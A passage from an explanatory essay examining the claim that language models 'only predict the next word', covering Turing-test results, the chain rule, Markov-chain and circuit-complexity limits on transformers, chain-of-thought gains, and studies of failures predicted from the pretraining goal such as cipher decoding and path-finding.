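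ELIZA and GPT-4o are different kinds of program despite their tie. GPT-4o, unlike ELIZA, can add seven and five, but judges tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games and made small talk in 61%. Jones and Bergen (2023) found a similar tie in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, where ELIZA passed in 22% of games and the older model GPT-3.5 in 20%.

Some judges chose ELIZA because it did not behave as they expected an AI to, so gullibility does not fully explain its score. One wrote, "I don't think AI would be so rude". By 2025 ELIZA could pass for human because it seemed less polite than a modern chatbot, whereas in 1966 it could do so because it seemed attentive.

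### Does knowing how it works change people's minds?

Weizenbaum's remark about magic is partly a claim about psychology, and *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) provides some evidence on it. In one of its seven studies, 1,000 people took a 17-question test about AI. They then used seven-point scales to rate statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry", their feelings of awe, and AI's ability to do things like compose a song or pilot a plane. With each additional correct answer, the average rating was 0.13 points lower for magic and 0.14 points lower for awe, but 0.07 points higher for ability.

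People who knew more about AI were less amazed by it but thought it could do more. They were also somewhat less interested in using it, which the researchers attribute to its seeming less magical to them. If Weizenbaum's observer had been typical, people who lost the sense of magic would also have thought less of the machine's abilities. ELIZA's script justified that lower opinion of ELIZA, but general knowledge about AI apparently did not lead people to think less of what AI could do.

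Tully and colleagues measured what people already knew and did not teach them anything, so their results cannot show that learning how AI works reduces wonder. People who score well on such a test may differ from others in many other ways. The test also covered AI in general, and the study did not check whether anyone's ratings of AI's abilities were accurate.

Santoro and Monin (2023) tested whether news of AI's progress changes people's standards. About 800 people read an article about either the AI revolution or trees, then rated how essential each of 20 traits was to being human. Ten were traits that AI shares, such as using logic and language, and ten were distinctively human, such as having a sense of humour and feeling love. Simmons reports that those who had read about AI rated the distinctively human traits higher. The researchers had also expected them to rate the shared traits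 lower, but they did not.

Santoro and Monin call their result the AI effect, but it differs from what McCorduck described. Their participants did not decide that logic matters less now that machines can use it. They also rated what is essential to being human rather than what counts as intelligence, so the experiment does not test McCorduck's observation directly. The article participants read was about what AI had achieved. Neither study taught people how a system works and then asked them to predict what it could do. Weizenbaum's readers could have made such predictions about ELIZA from his script alone.

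## What next-word prediction rules out: output format, training goal and architecture

"It only predicts the next word" can describe a language model's output, its pretraining goal, or its architecture, which is a transformer that does a fixed amount of arithmetic before each token. A limit that follows from one of these doesn't necessarily follow from the others.

### One word at a time

A man might end 60% of his letters with "Yours sincerely", 30% with "Yours faithfully" and 10% with "Best wishes", choosing the whole phrase before he writes any of it. A program could produce the same endings word by word. It would write "Yours" with probability 0.9 and "Best" with probability 0.1. After "Yours", it would write "sincerely" with probability 2/3 and "faithfully" with probability 1/3. The probability of "Yours sincerely" would then be 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6, the same as in the man's letters.

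The same trick works for any text. By the definition of conditional probability, P(A, B) = P(A) × P(B | A). If A is the first word of a text and B the second, this gives P(x₁, x₂) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁). Now let A be the first two words together and B the third:

P(x₁, x₂, x₃) = P(x₁, x₂) × P(x₃ | x₁, x₂) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × P(x₃ | x₁, x₂)

Repeating the step for each further word gives the chain rule:

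P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The left side is the probability of a whole text, and the right side is a product of next-word probabilities. The derivation makes no assumption about where the text comes from, so it also applies to a novelist's writing. A program that had the novelist's next-word probabilities, which nobody knows, would write each possible novel exactly as often as the novelist would. The output format therefore excludes no text. A model that samples its tokens can in principle produce any token sequence, because the softmax gives every token a probability above zero.

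A program that produces one word at a time can still plan ahead, because correct next-word probabilities depend on what can follow. The 0.9 for "Yours" is the sum of 0.6 and 0.3, the probabilities of the two endings that begin with it. Likewise, to predict the first word of a rhyming line correctly, a program must take account of which lines can end in a rhyme. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes work in which researchers traced the computations inside a model and found that it had picked out candidate rhymes before it began the line.

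The chain rule guarantees that the right probabilities exist, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone can compute them. After "The smaller prime factor of this 600-digit number is", one digit has a probability of 1 and the others 0, but for a well-chosen number, nobody has published a practical way to find the right digit. Producing the answer one digit at a time makes factoring neither easier nor harder.

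### Counting and computing

An n-gram model has the same output format as a large language model and gets its probabilities by counting. A model that looks at the last two words uses the formula

P(c | a, b) = count(a b c) / count(a b)

If "on the" occurs 1,000 times in the data and "on the stove" 4 times, "stove" gets a probability of 0.004 after "on the". If "purple kettle" occurs but "purple kettle sang" never does, "sang" gets a probability of 0 after "purple kettle", and by the chain rule every text that contains "purple kettle sang" also gets 0. If "purple kettle" never occurs, the formula gives 0/0. Engineers work around this by using shorter sequences, such as the words that follow "kettle" alone, but this ignores "purple".

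A longer context makes the problem much worse. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives 50,000², or 2.5 billion, possible two-token contexts and about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible thousand-token contexts. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) calculates that a full table of GPT-3's next-token probabilities would have about 10⁹⁶³² entries, whereas its training data had about 5 × 10¹¹ tokens.

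Most of those contexts are gibberish, but even if a writer had only two sensible choices at each token, there would be 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹, sensible texts of a thousand tokens. Almost every long prompt is therefore new to the model, and a table of counts for whole prompts would have no counts for it. Even for two-token contexts, a full table would need about 700 times as many entries as GPT-3 has parameters, so GPT-3 could not have stored one.

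So a large model has to compute probabilities for contexts that never occurred in its data. It can do this because words that occur in similar surroundings end up with similar lists of numbers. Millière and Buckner give the example of "age" and "epoch". When training changes how the model handles sentences about an age, the change partly carries over to sentences about an epoch. A table of counts has a separate row for each word, so the counts for one don't affect the estimates for the other. In some earlier networks, subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gave roughly the list for "queen".

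This argument rules out the lookup table, but a model could still memorise a great deal. Millière and Buckner discuss "Blockhead", a machine imagined by the philosopher Ned Block in 1981 that holds an intelligent conversation by looking up replies a large team prepared in advance. They argue that language models are more than this, but concede that many of GPT-4's feats may come from something similar. Neural networks can memorise the labels of huge numbers of examples even when researchers assign the labels at random, so that there is no rule to learn. A model that can compute answers to unfamiliar questions can still recite answers to familiar ones, so researchers need to check each impressive result against the training data.

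Zekri and colleagues also found a task on which models do better than counting. They gave sequences produced by a random process to language models from 2023 and 2024. The models estimated the process's probabilities more accurately than a frequency-based method that has the best possible worst-case guarantee.

### The Markov chain description

Some critics describe a language model as a Markov chain, a process in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present state. Snakes and ladders is an example, because a player's next square depends only on the current square and the dice. The description makes it sound as if a language model's next word doesn't depend on earlier text.

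The claim that a language model is a Markov chain is correct. Zekri and colleagues prove that any model that produces text token by token, with a vocabulary of T tokens and a context window (the maximum length of text it can take into account) of K tokens, is a Markov chain with roughly Tᴷ states. The next state of a Markov chain depends only on the present one, but here the present state is all the text in the window, which can run to hundreds of pages. Any computer with a finite memory is also a Markov chain if the state is everything in its memory, so being a Markov chain does not prevent a system from playing chess.

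The description does exclude a few things, though none of them bears on whether a model can pass an exam. Text that has dropped out of the context window cannot affect the next token, although Lin points out that many products store notes outside the model and put them back into the window when they seem relevant. A model that wrote forever would also eventually produce text unrelated to its prompt. Zekri and colleagues observed this in a toy model with two tokens and a window of three, which has only 14 states. The prompt's influence was gone after about 30 steps at a temperature of 2 and after about 300 at a temperature of 1, but at 0.2 it persisted after a million.

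Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, tries to use the description to rule out reasoning as well. If a model reasoned, Højer argues, rewording a problem without changing its logic would barely change the probabilities of the possible continuations, and a valid conclusion would get a probability close to 1 once the premises were in the prompt. Højer defines two measurable quantities for these conditions, ε for the effect of rewording and δ for the shortfall from 1. Training only fits the model to a body of text, which does not force ε or δ to be small. Højer concludes that whatever consistency a model has is a statistical regularity of its data and should not count as reasoning.

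The conclusion that nothing guarantees consistency follows from the training goal. The Markov property is irrelevant to it, since a theorem-proving program on an ordinary computer is also a Markov chain and never draws an invalid conclusion. The lack of a guarantee matters to anyone who needs one, but the argument gives no estimate of ε or δ, so it cannot be used to predict how often a model will contradict itself. People are not guaranteed to be consistent either. Højer cites Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman on the principle that rewording should not matter, but they are well known for experiments in which it mattered a great deal to human subjects.

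### What the training goal leaves open

The strongest deflationary claims usually start from the goal of pretraining. Keller and Eisenmann quote David Leslie's conclusion that language models "stitch together vectorized symbol strings based on the probabilities of their co-occurrence". They reply that a simple goal does not imply simple processing. Evolution, for example, favours whatever survives and reproduces, and it has produced animals that defend territories and form friendships.

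Addition shows how little the training goal reveals about a network's method. There are 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers, and a large network could store all their sums. There are about 8 × 10¹⁹ pairs of ten-digit numbers, far more than the number of tokens in any training set, so a network that reliably completes those sums must have some method for adding. Pretraining penalises wrong digits regardless of how the network computed them, so the goal alone doesn't show whether a particular network stores sums, carries digits or does something in between.

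The evolutionary comparison shows only that a simple goal can produce complicated machinery, not that pretraining has done so. For evidence that it has, Keller and Eisenmann turn to studies of trained networks. When researchers asked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, they traced one internal step from Dallas to Texas and another from Texas to Austin. A model that had only stored the fact that "Austin" often appears near "Dallas" would not need the step through Texas. Keller and Eisenmann acknowledge that such tracing works for only some prompts. It therefore shows what a network can contain, but not what it usually does.

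The training goal is more informative about what training favours. It rewards likely text, whether or not the text is true, and gives common material more weight than rare material. Researchers have used these facts to predict specific failures.

### Rewarding correct answers

Since late 2024 developers have relied heavily on a form of post-training that rewards correct answers. They give the model a problem with a known answer and let it write, say, sixteen solutions. A program checks the final answers. Suppose four are right. Each right solution gets a reward of 1 and each wrong one 0, so the average is 0.25. In a simple version of the method, the training program then adjusts the parameters to increase

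(reward − average reward) × ln P(solution)

added up over all sixteen. The right solutions have a weight of +0.75 and become more probable, and the wrong ones have a weight of −0.25 and become less so. By the chain rule, ln P(solution) is the sum of the logarithms of the next-token probabilities, the same quantities that pretraining uses. But the model wrote this text itself, so there is no existing text for it to predict.

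Pretraining and training with a reward for correct answers can push the same probability in opposite directions. Suppose the web gives only two answers to a question, the correct one 70% of the time and a wrong one 30% of the time. If a model gives the correct answer with probability p, its average penalty in pretraining is −0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p). This is lowest at p = 0.7, where it is about 0.61. At p = 0.99 it is about 1.39, so pretraining penalises a model for being right more often than its sources. If training instead gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is p, which is highest when the model always answers correctly.

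After such training, the goal no longer implies that the model will say what people usually say, because the model is rewarded for the right answer even when the usual one is wrong. But if all sixteen solutions are wrong, the average is 0, every weight is 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem. This training therefore strengthens what a model already gets right occasionally.

Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist, writes of next-token prediction that "it is an engineering fact that this is what an LLM does". He finds it noteworthy that this is enough to solve reasoning problems the model has not seen before, so the remark is hardly deflationary. Højer goes further and maintains that even with written-out reasoning, a model is still optimising for the most likely next token given a corpus. That is true of a base model but false of one that developers have since trained on correct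 answers. Lin accepts "next-token predictor" as an accurate account of the mechanism but points out that predictions can implement a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, when a program runs the model in a loop with tools. Shanahan is right about the output format and Lin about what the system as a whole does, but it is a mistake to infer the model's goal from its output format.

### Wallpaper cleaner and the gene's-eye view

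In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024), the philosophers Grzankowski, Downes and Forber give two arguments against the word "just".

On an influential view, a thing's function is what its designers made it to do, and a new use changes that function only if the makers also begin to improve the thing for that use. Play-Doh was a wallpaper cleaner until children started playing with it. The manufacturer then sold it as a toy and added colours and moulds, so its function changed. WD-40 was made to displace water, but many people use it as a lubricant. The philosophers who give this example say it is still just a water displacer because, as far as they can tell, its makers have not altered it to lubricate better.

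They apply this to language models. A model does nothing but arithmetic, yet hardly anyone calls it just a number cruncher, because developers adjust the arithmetic to predict tokens. Developers then adjust the same model to answer questions and give advice. Anyone who calls the model a token predictor because of the first adjustment has no good reason not to call it a question answerer too because of the second.

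This seems to be the right way to classify the systems, but the classification has little to do with what they can do. A toy that bores every child is still a toy, and a model trained to give advice would be an advice-giver by this standard even if its advice were terrible. The standard also makes a base model just a next-token predictor, although base models can do things nobody specifically trained them to do. GPT-3, for example, could translate a sentence when given a few examples in its prompt.

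The other argument, which is more useful here, concerns explanation. Suppose developers train one model to answer questions about baseball and another to give baking advice. The first can name the pitchers of the 1970s but can't explain how to whisk an egg. Both models predict the next token, so next-token prediction can't explain this difference. The philosophers compare people who say models "just" predict the next token with biologists who took a gene's-eye view of evolution and treated genes as the only things that natural selection acts on. Some genes spread by copying themselves at the expense of the rest of the genome, and to understand the damage a biologist has to look at the genome as well. In the same way, a model assembles a paragraph by predicting the next token, but the paragraph's structure depends on a network of learned associations between tokens.

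The training data explain the difference between the two models, as a defender of "just" can reply, but the slogan adds nothing to that explanation. The philosophers weaken their case when they suggest that a system which predicted each token from the previous one alone might be a mere next-token predictor. Nobody who uses the phrase about ChatGPT thinks that it ignores everything before the last word. Their comparison with biology is also less secure than they suggest, because the gene's-eye view still has defenders. The baseball example holds without that comparison, because we cannot use a description that fits two systems equally well to predict which of them will succeed at a task.

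### A fixed amount of computation per token

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and text passes through each layer once for every new token. A longer prompt gives each layer more tokens to process but adds no layers. The fixed number of layers has led to proofs that a transformer cannot do certain computations in a single pass.

Suppose someone rearranges a row of five cups, labelled A to E, by following a list of instructions. If the first instruction moves the third cup to the front, ABCDE becomes CABDE. If the next moves the last cup to the middle, the result is CAEBD. The same two instructions in the opposite order give EABCD. Because the order matters, counting the instructions of each kind isn't enough to work out the final arrangement. The position of a clock hand after a hundred moves is much easier to work out, because the moves can be added up in any order.

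Somebody could save time with the cups by combining neighbouring instructions in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on. For 128 instructions this takes seven rounds, and each doubling of the list adds one more. A transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot keep adding rounds as the list grows. It might use a cleverer method, but whether one exists is a question for complexity theory, which classifies computational problems by the resources they require.

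The theory describes such a computation as a circuit, a network of simple gates. TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve using gates for "and", "or", "not" and "most of the inputs are 1". The number of gates can grow no faster than some fixed power of the input length. NC¹ contains TC⁰ and allows the depth to grow with the logarithm of the input length. The cup problem, restricted to rearrangements that amount to an even number of swaps, is among the hardest problems in NC¹, so if TC⁰ contained it, the two classes would be the same.

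*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) sets out what follows for transformers, building on earlier work by Merrill, Sabharwal and others. A transformer can solve only problems in TC⁰ if it has a fixed number of layers, stores each number with a precision proportional to the logarithm of the input's length, and answers immediately after reading the input. So if TC⁰ and NC¹ are different, no such transformer can solve the cup problem for lists of every length, whatever its parameters. The proof replaces each part of each layer with a small circuit of fixed depth and joins the circuits together. The total depth is fixed because the number of layers is fixed.

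Most theorists believe that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, but nobody has proved it. According to an August survey, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026), it is still open whether TC⁰ contains every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time, a far larger class than NC¹. AI models are now settling questions in this field quickly. A blog post of 25 November, *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026), lists several such results from that month, including a proof that two other classes, VP and VNP, differ, but none that separates TC⁰ from NC¹.

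The theorem covers lists of every length but doesn't give the length at which a particular model will fail. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) measured that length for small transformers they trained on a version of the cup problem with 60 possible arrangements. A two-layer network tracked about the first 8 rearrangements, a four-layer network about 30, and an eight-layer network about 110.

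### Writing out the steps

People solve the cup problem by writing down the new order after each instruction, and a language model can do the same. The text stores the current order, so for each new line the model only has to apply one instruction to the line before, which takes only a few layers. Researchers call these written steps a chain of thought. The model makes another pass through all its layers for each token in the chain, so the total depth of the computation grows with the length of the text.

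Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much difference this makes for an input of length n, using a slightly idealised transformer for the more favourable results:

| Tokens written before the answer | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most the problems that need memory proportional to log n |
| About n | Many more, including the cup problem |
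| Up to a fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

With no cap on the number of tokens, according to Kolaitis and Sengupta, a transformer can simulate any Turing machine, and so any computer program. (Real models have a finite context window, so this is true of them only in the sense in which it is true of a laptop.)

He and colleagues tested the difference directly. Small transformers that wrote out the running arrangement solved every list they received, up to 128 instructions. When the researchers replaced the written steps with filler just before the answer, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the 1.7% expected from guessing among 60 arrangements. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer changed what the models wrote but not what they could do in a single pass. After this training, they got 71% to 80% right on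 lists of 32 instructions with their written steps and 1.4% to 1.9% without them.

Their results for larger models are harder to interpret. The open model Qwen3-32B solved 62% of lists of four instructions with its written reasoning and at most 3% without it. But it did equally badly without written steps on the clock problem, which a circuit of fixed depth can solve. The theorem does not explain that failure, or why the model missed 38% of very short lists even when it could write at any length. Training may not produce a solution even when the architecture permits one. He and colleagues also saw this in their small models, which got only a quarter of the long lists right without written steps on another puzzle that a circuit of fixed depth can solve.

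This is the clearest case in which a mechanical fact about language models rules out a definite result, but the limit comes from the transformer architecture, not from next-word prediction. A transformer that sorts texts into two categories and never produces a token has the same limit. A recurrent network, an older design that updates an internal memory after each word, can predict the next word without this limit. The limit also disappears when a transformer writes one token after another and reads back what it has written, which is what people mean when they call it autocomplete. The AI proofs that Aaronson lists came from models that write at great length before they answer.

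### The Redescription Fallacy

When Millière and Buckner warn against the Redescription Fallacy, they have in mind people who deny that a language model could be a good model of some human mental capacity. The argument has the same form when the capacity is an ordinary skill. Written out in full, it runs as follows:

1. Everything a language model does consists of next-token predictions.
2. Nothing whose operations consist entirely of next-token predictions can have capacity φ.
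3. Therefore, a language model cannot have capacity φ.

The argument is valid, and premise 1 is true if it concerns only the output. But the conclusion does not follow without premise 2, which people who argue this way usually leave out. One of Millière and Buckner's examples is the brain, which we can describe as a collection of firing neurons. We do not conclude that brains cannot think, because we do not accept that a collection of firing neurons is incapable of thought.

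Millière and Buckner ask for separate evidence, which has to establish premise 2, that such a system is inherently incapable of φ. Assuming that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, the theorem about the cups proves a version of this premise in which "a single pass through a fixed number of layers" replaces "next-token predictions" and φ is the ability to solve lists of every length. When the premise is about next-token prediction itself, it is false for any capacity that consists in producing certain texts, because of the chain rule. It could still be true for a capacity that involves more than producing text, and some critics think that understanding is one.

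A critic can fairly object that we already know brains think, so any argument that they can't must be flawed, whereas we don't know whether language models think. The example of the brain shows that the inference is unreliable, but it leaves open whether the conclusion about language models is true.

The critic's best reply is to argue that language models are likely to learn shallow methods, and to drop the claim that they cannot learn general ones. Training on text rewards shortcuts, which are often easier to learn than general methods, and a model that has learned a shortcut will look competent until someone changes the problem. The critic can therefore reasonably expect shallow methods until there is evidence of something better. Millière and Buckner have some sympathy with this view. They note that psychologists who study animals have long preferred to explain behaviour by simple processes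 where these are sufficient, and they propose that experiments on language models should try to refute the hypothesis of Blockhead-style lookup. The critic also gets some support from He and colleagues' small models, which failed to learn the puzzle although a solution was within their reach.

But on this version, the critic has to accept that successes count against the hypothesis, at least when the problems are new and the model also solves altered forms of them. The critic also has to say where the shortcuts will fail. "It only predicts the next word" is too vague for that, but the critic can sometimes work it out from the particular things that training rewards.

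## Failures that were predicted from the training goal

The rot-13 cipher replaces each letter with the one thirteen places later in the alphabet, so "stay" becomes "fgnl". Moving each letter back thirteen places decodes any message, whether it is a newspaper sentence or nonsense. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, predicted from the goal of pretraining that language models would nevertheless do better on the newspaper sentence.

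### From the training goal to an error

McCoy and colleagues borrowed their method from biology and cognitive science. People get back pain partly because the human spine evolved in animals that walked on four legs, and language models may have similar weaknesses if people use them for something other than predicting internet text. Even when a model decodes a cipher, it looks for the most probable output given the input. By Bayes' theorem,

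P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The first factor on the right measures how well the coded message fits a candidate answer, and the second measures how common that answer is as a piece of text. For a cipher, every wrong answer has a fit of exactly 0, so how common an answer is should make no difference. But a network trained on examples only estimates the fit, and its estimates are seldom exactly 0.

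Suppose a model is decoding a sentence that contains the word "chanted", and it estimates the fit with the code at 0.9 for "chanted" and 0.1 for "changed". If "changed" is fifty times as common in that position, it scores 0.1 × 50 = 5 against 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for "chanted", so the model gives "changed" a probability of about 85%. With perfect estimates of 1 and 0, the model would choose "chanted" however rare it was. *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4 decoded "chanted" as "changed" in a sentence about names that people had "chanted" for security reasons. On sentences of this kind, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave the more common word more often than the correct one.

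The same reasoning implies that a model should be better at tasks that are common in its training data than at rare tasks that are equally simple, because more examples help it estimate the fit more accurately. An unlikely input should also reduce accuracy somewhat, but less than an unlikely answer does, because networks can often apply a procedure to inputs that were not in their training data.

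McCoy and colleagues tested how the likelihood of the answer affects accuracy, using 100 sentences from a news site, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" They made a less likely version of each by swapping in odd words ("Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?"), and a very unlikely one by shuffling the words of that version. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the ordinary sentences and 13% of the shuffled ones. When it had to put a reversed list of words back in order, it scored 97% if the answer was a likely sentence and 53% if it was not.

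Accuracy differed even more between common and rare tasks. Rot-13 is popular in online forums for hiding spoilers, and it is more than a hundred times as common on the web as rot-12. GPT-4 scored at least 50% on shifts of 1, 3 and 13, the three most common, and under 3% on all the others. In one case with a shift of 10, it answered "To be or not to be". The formula also explains this error, because when a model can't compute how well an answer fits the input, its output depends only on the second factor, how common the answer is, and famous quotations are very common text.

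As predicted, unlikely inputs made little difference on most tasks. The large exception was when the model had to give a public figure's birthday. McCoy and colleagues had reason to expect this exception, since nobody can work out a birthday from a name.

These predictions failed in some cases. Claude 3 formed acronyms about equally well whether or not the result was a likely word, and it could decode some rare shifts, which suggests that it had learned a more general method. The 2023 preprint contains both the predictions and the results, so there is no public record that the predictions came first. But the argument for the predictions doesn't rely on the results, and anyone can repeat the tests on later models.

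McCoy and colleagues claim only that some tasks are harder than others for a language model, not that it can't do them, so a correct answer to an unlikely cipher does not refute them. However, once a model gets everything right, accuracy can no longer show whether some tasks are harder for it. They also acknowledge that any system that models text would probably favour likely answers, and that any statistical learner would probably do better on common tasks. The experiments are therefore evidence about learning from text in general, more than about predicting one word at a time.

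### Newer models

OpenAI trained o1, released in September 2024, to reason at length before it answers. McCoy, Yao and colleagues found in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) that o1 decoded 92% of the most likely sentences and 47% of the least likely. It did far better than GPT-4 on both, but the gap between them was 45 percentage points for o1, up from 38 for GPT-4.

The o1 model did almost as well on rare tasks as on common ones until the researchers made the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", for example, it was better at sorting the list into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order. It formed acronyms from the second letters of words with 99.9% accuracy, compared with 100% for first letters, but used far more tokens for second letters. For three of the five kinds of task, however, it used about as many tokens on the rare version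 as on the common one.

This follow-up was a less risky test than the original. McCoy and colleagues wrote that training for reasoning might have removed the effects, or that pretraining might have preserved them, so either result could have been consistent with their general approach. The original prediction held, though a different result would have contradicted it.

The evidence from later studies is patchier. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) gives an example in which GPT-4o, a 2024 model, had to decode nonsense words. Its written steps were correct, but its answer began with "ranker", where the letters spell "rakibo", so the pull towards a real word persisted even after the model had worked out the letters correctly. Chen, Huang and Chen (2026), in *Strategy-Induct*, found that OpenAI's o3-mini could decode 98.4% of single words across all 25 shifts, so the rarity of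 a shift hardly affected its accuracy. But they used only words from the most probable group, so they did not test the effect of unlikely answers.

Two studies examined the source of these effects more closely. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) controlled how often examples of a task appeared in the training data of models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters. Larger models learned rare tasks that smaller ones missed. This is better evidence that frequency matters than comparisons between ciphers on the web, and it also gives reason to expect the effect to shrink as models grow. Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, asked small Gemma and Llama models which shift had produced a string of random letters. The models favoured some shifts even though random letters are not evidence for any of them, but the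 favoured shifts differed between models, so a shared web frequency cannot be the whole explanation.

Programming gives the most practical test. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested five models on 80 problems. The best model solved all of them in Python, but none solved more than about 11% in any of five obscure languages, such as Brainfuck. The code-sharing site GitHub has about 340 times as many Python projects as Brainfuck projects. Rarity doesn't fully explain the low scores, because the inventors of these languages also made them awkward on purpose. Brainfuck, for example, has only eight commands. The models' best score in the obscure languages was in Befunge-98, even though it is much rarer on GitHub than Brainfuck.

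Three months later, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) reported tests of models that had tools for editing and running programs. GPT-5.4 had solved 2 of the 80 Brainfuck problems at its first attempt without tools. With them it solved 79, usually by writing a Python program that produced the Brainfuck code. When the researchers forbade this, it solved 29. As the theory implies, GPT-5.4 was still much weaker when it had to write the rare language itself. But predicting from the first study that such models couldn't produce working Brainfuck would have been a mistake.

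### A path that training does not find

McCoy and colleagues predicted that some tasks would be harder than others. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) made the stronger claim that next-token training can fail completely on a simple task even when the model has seen plenty of examples.

In their task, several separate paths lead out from a starting point. The model reads the links between points in random order, along with the start and the goal, and has to write out the path from start to goal. Suppose the links are 3→25, 7→12, 31→18, 7→31, 12→40 and 7→3, the start is 7 and the goal is 25. The answer is easy to find by working backwards, because only 3 leads to 25 and only 7 leads to 3, so the path is 7, 3, 25.

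During ordinary training, a model predicts each token from the correct earlier tokens. To predict 25, it is given "7, 3", so it only needs to find the link that begins with 3. This shortcut works everywhere except at the first step, where three links lead out of 7. A model soon learns the shortcut, and from then on it learns nothing about how to reach the goal from the later points on the path.

The first step is the only one that can still teach the model to look ahead, but to get that step right the model has to trace the entire path back from the goal. A method that gets even one link wrong does no better than guessing, so training gives no signal of partial progress. *The Belief State Transformer* (2024) proves that finding the right path at this point is at least as hard as learning parity, which means learning to tell whether a list of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. Changing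 any one digit reverses the answer, so a rule that ignores even one digit does no better than guessing.

If this account is right, a trained model should choose its first step at random and then follow that path correctly to its end, even if that is the wrong goal. With d paths, it should succeed 1/d of the time, or 50% for two paths and 20% for five. Bachmann and Nagarajan trained a small transformer, GPT-2, and Mamba, which has a different design, on up to 200,000 examples. On new diagrams of the same shape, all three scored close to 1/d. When they supplied a random first step, the models followed that path almost every time, except on diagrams with many paths, which were hard to train on.

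Two changes to the training at least partly fixed the failure. When the models wrote the path backwards from the goal, even those trained from scratch learned the task, because each step then had only one possible link. The other change was to hide the correct earlier tokens during training, which removed the shortcut. This worked on some of the easier diagrams, but in most cases the models could not even fit the training examples. These results show that the architecture was capable of the task and that the failure came from what the models were given during training.

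Other researchers have confirmed the failure but disagree about its cause. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) reports that transformers again failed after ordinary training. On a diagram with five paths of length five, only a model that also learned to predict the order of upcoming tokens got a perfect score. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) calls the task a textbook counterexample to next-token learning. But Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, showed that models can learn the task with ordinary training in altered settings, and that showing them the same diagram with different goals helps. He attributes part of the problem to how the task is represented. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) still treats it as an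 open question whether the usual kind of language model can learn the original version from ordinary training.

A model that can write notes before it answers can easily avoid this failure by tracing the path backwards in its notes. Bachmann and Nagarajan therefore suggest training on written reasoning, but they doubt that it would work for looser tasks such as fiction. They conjecture that models will invent conflicts arbitrarily and then force a contrived ending, because an author has to settle the backstory before writing the conflict that depends on it. Many readers of machine-written stories may recognise this pattern, but Bachmann and Nagarajan acknowledge that their conjecture is hard to test.

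### Errors that multiply

A better-known argument concerns the writing of text, not training. Yann LeCun, who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, made it popular through his lectures, although researchers had studied similar problems since at least 2006. If a model has a probability e of choosing a wrong token at each step, the probability that all n tokens of an answer are right is

(1 − e)ⁿ

With e = 0.001 and n = 1,000, this is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37. For 10,000 tokens it is about 1 in 22,000. The formula assumes that errors are independent, so every token is equally likely to be wrong whatever came before it. It also assumes that the model never corrects an error and that a single wrong token makes the whole answer wrong.

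If the formula applied to the agents of 2026, they could not complete long tasks as they do. The model that tested and rebalanced Willison's game worked for twelve hours. If a run like that takes a million tokens, then at an error rate of 0.001 per token, its chance of success would be less than 1 in 10⁴³⁴. For a 50% chance, the model could make no more than about one error per 1.4 million tokens.

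A model that can detect and correct its errors is much more likely to finish a long task, even if its error rate per token stays the same. Suppose a task of 10,000 tokens consists of ten stages of 1,000, and a reliable test after each stage shows whether it worked. Each attempt at a stage still succeeds only 37% of the time. But if the model may try each stage up to ten times, it has about a 99% chance of completing a given stage and about a 90% chance of completing all ten.

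Sharma and colleagues describe a small case of a model correcting its errors. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 1,884-character Brainfuck program directly, and it failed the tests. The model then wrote a Python program that generated a Brainfuck program thirteen times as long, which passed. When the researchers allowed more test runs, giving the models more chances to correct errors, Opus solved more problems, but the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 still solved almost none.

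Bachmann and Nagarajan pointed out in 2024 that a program could check a model's output and make it backtrack, so the weak point in LeCun's argument was visible before agents became good at long tasks. The argument still has some force where there is no reliable test, as in a long chain of historical inference, but even there the risk of error is unlikely to be spread evenly over the tokens. In the path-finding task, all of the risk is at the first step, and a longer path does not add to it.

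### Confident falsehoods

Language models sometimes state falsehoods fluently and without any sign of doubt, which researchers call hallucination. This is to be expected, because pretraining rewards likely text whether or not it is true.

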